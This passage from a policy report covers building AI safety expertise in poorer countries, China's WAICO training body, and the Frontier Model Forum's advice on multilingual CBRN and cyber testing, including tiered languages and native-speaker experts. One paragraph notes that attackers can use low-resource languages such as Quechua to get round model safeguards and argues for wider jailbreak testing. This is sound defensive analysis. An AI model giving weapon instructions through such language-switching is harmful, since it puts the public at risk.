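People who move abroad may still help by recommending students, reviewing a test remotely or returning later with better contacts. But a regulator can't count on this help when a developer wants an answer within days.

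Training people while they keep their jobs probably reduces the risk that they leave permanently. The UN panel suggests temporary placements for regulators' technical staff, joint doctorates with regional universities, and national or regional safety institutes. A placement works best if the official has a post to return to and a salary that makes returning attractive. Otherwise even an excellent programme may end up training staff for the existing centres.

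Capacity is also uneven within regions. Olofsson reports that four countries receive 83% of the funding for African AI start-ups. Start-up funding isn't the same as safety expertise, but specialists tend to go where there are jobs. A regional programme that chose only the strongest applicants could therefore widen the gap between Kenya and Mozambique.

### China's new organisation

China has made training central to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). More followed, including Vietnam, Brunei, Iran, Sudan and Togo on 31 July (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

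*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China, lists 37 WAICO members as of August. The table compares them with the members of the institutes' network and the UN panel, counting Russia and Georgia in Europe and Türkiye in Asia.

| Region | Institutes' network (members) | UN panel (people) | WAICO (countries) |
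|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| Asia | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Europe | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| North America | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Oceania | 1 | 1 | 0 |

WAICO reaches many of the governments that the institutes' network leaves out, including those of Mozambique and Vietnam. Kenya is the only country in both. Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador are in neither.

WAICO's first priority is building capacity through training, joint research and exchanges between policymakers. It also plans to match countries that want AI with those that supply it, and to support the UN's work. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. If all the places went to WAICO's other 36 members, each would get about 28 a year.

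That would be a large number for a small regulator, but the places may have little to do with oversight. A course on using AI in farming and a course on testing whether a model gives dangerous advice would both count as AI training. At the African study's price, 5,000 places on five-day courses would cost about $10 million, and longer courses would cost far more.

WAICO has delivered little so far because it is still being set up. In November, China became the first of the then 38 founding members to approve the agreement, and preparations for full operation were continuing, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Nobody can yet judge its courses or find out where its trainees work.

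The main objection to WAICO is that members may adopt Chinese standards because they lack the expertise to question them. SESEC considers this an open question. Chatham House sees WAICO as China's attempt to counterbalance American influence on AI norms, and criticises both Washington and Beijing for concentrating on who may have AI rather than on what models do. WAICO also plans to match buyers with suppliers, which creates a conflict of interest because it would be promoting AI while teaching officials to evaluate it. Officials who learn from WAICO should therefore learn to test suppliers' claims, including those of Chinese suppliers.

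The same caution applies to training from American companies or the British government. An authority in Hanoi could take courses from several providers and compare what each leaves out. It could also ask each provider whether the course will use Vietnamese examples and whether the authority's staff may keep and change the test materials afterwards.

### What developers have promised

Developers made the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes the commitments as recognising the need to strengthen models' multilingual abilities and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultures. Recognising this need does not oblige a company to test its models in a particular language, such as Quechua, by a set date.

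The forum represents leading developers, and its brief of 7 July is more specific. It deals with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN), for which nearly all public tests are in English. It recommends the following:

- sorting languages into tiers, with full tests for the most important, basic tests for others, and a minimum level of safety for languages with little digital text
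- employing native speakers who also know the dangerous subject
- checking automated judges separately in each language
- reporting results by language and type of harm instead of giving one overall score
- measuring how much a model adds to what someone could already find by searching in that language.

These recommendations address many of the faults that the joint test in ten languages exposed, but they are hard to carry out. The forum acknowledges that few people have both expertise in weapons or cyberattacks and fluency in the right language, and it calls for more training. Export controls may also restrict who can handle the test questions, which could prevent an institute in Nairobi, for example, from seeing a test it had been asked to help write. The forum names government institutes as natural partners because they can bring together local experts and provide secure facilities.

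Quechua would probably fall into the lowest tier for general tests. The forum wants jailbreak tests to cover more languages, because an attacker can use any language to get round a safeguard. A developer that followed this advice might check whether someone could use Quechua to get instructions for a weapon, but never check the model's answers to Quechua speakers' questions about antibiotics. The brief is about severe risks, so an authority would have to ask for tests of everyday advice separately.

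### Is this inclusion superficial?

Olofsson, a UN programme officer writing in a personal capacity, calls much of the recent activity "performative multilingualism". In her view, companies and governments treat the language problem as a shortage of data, so they add languages and publish scores while outsiders still decide what counts as a good answer. She wants communities to have authority over how others collect and use their language data, and regulators to treat poor performance in a relevant language as a safety risk.

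She notes that the EU's AI Act does not require high-risk systems to work equally well in all the languages of the people they serve. She also objects that the 2026 International AI Safety Report has no separate risk category for differences between languages. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the same report describes research on multilingual safety as underdeveloped. These points are compatible, because a report can call for more research on a problem without ranking it among the main risks.

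The title of her article is an overstatement for some languages. The tests described earlier showed that the gap has become small for leading commercial models in several languages with plenty of digital text. But her argument about control doesn't depend on that gap, because a model could score as well in Yoruba as in English on questions that no Yoruba speaker would have chosen.

Local control won't guarantee a good test either. A community group might lack the medical knowledge to grade an answer about antibiotics, or favour one dialect over another. Agreeing on questions with several communities also takes longer than translating an English list. For a fast-moving product, some officials might reasonably start with a translated test and replace it later.

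If a developer pays translators to put 200 English questions into Quechua and publishes an average score, it has improved its coverage. Pharmacists and Quechua speakers in Cusco gain some control over the test if they write the questions, see the separate Quechua result and can require a reply when an answer is dangerous. Either approach could meet the New Delhi commitments, as the forum describes them.
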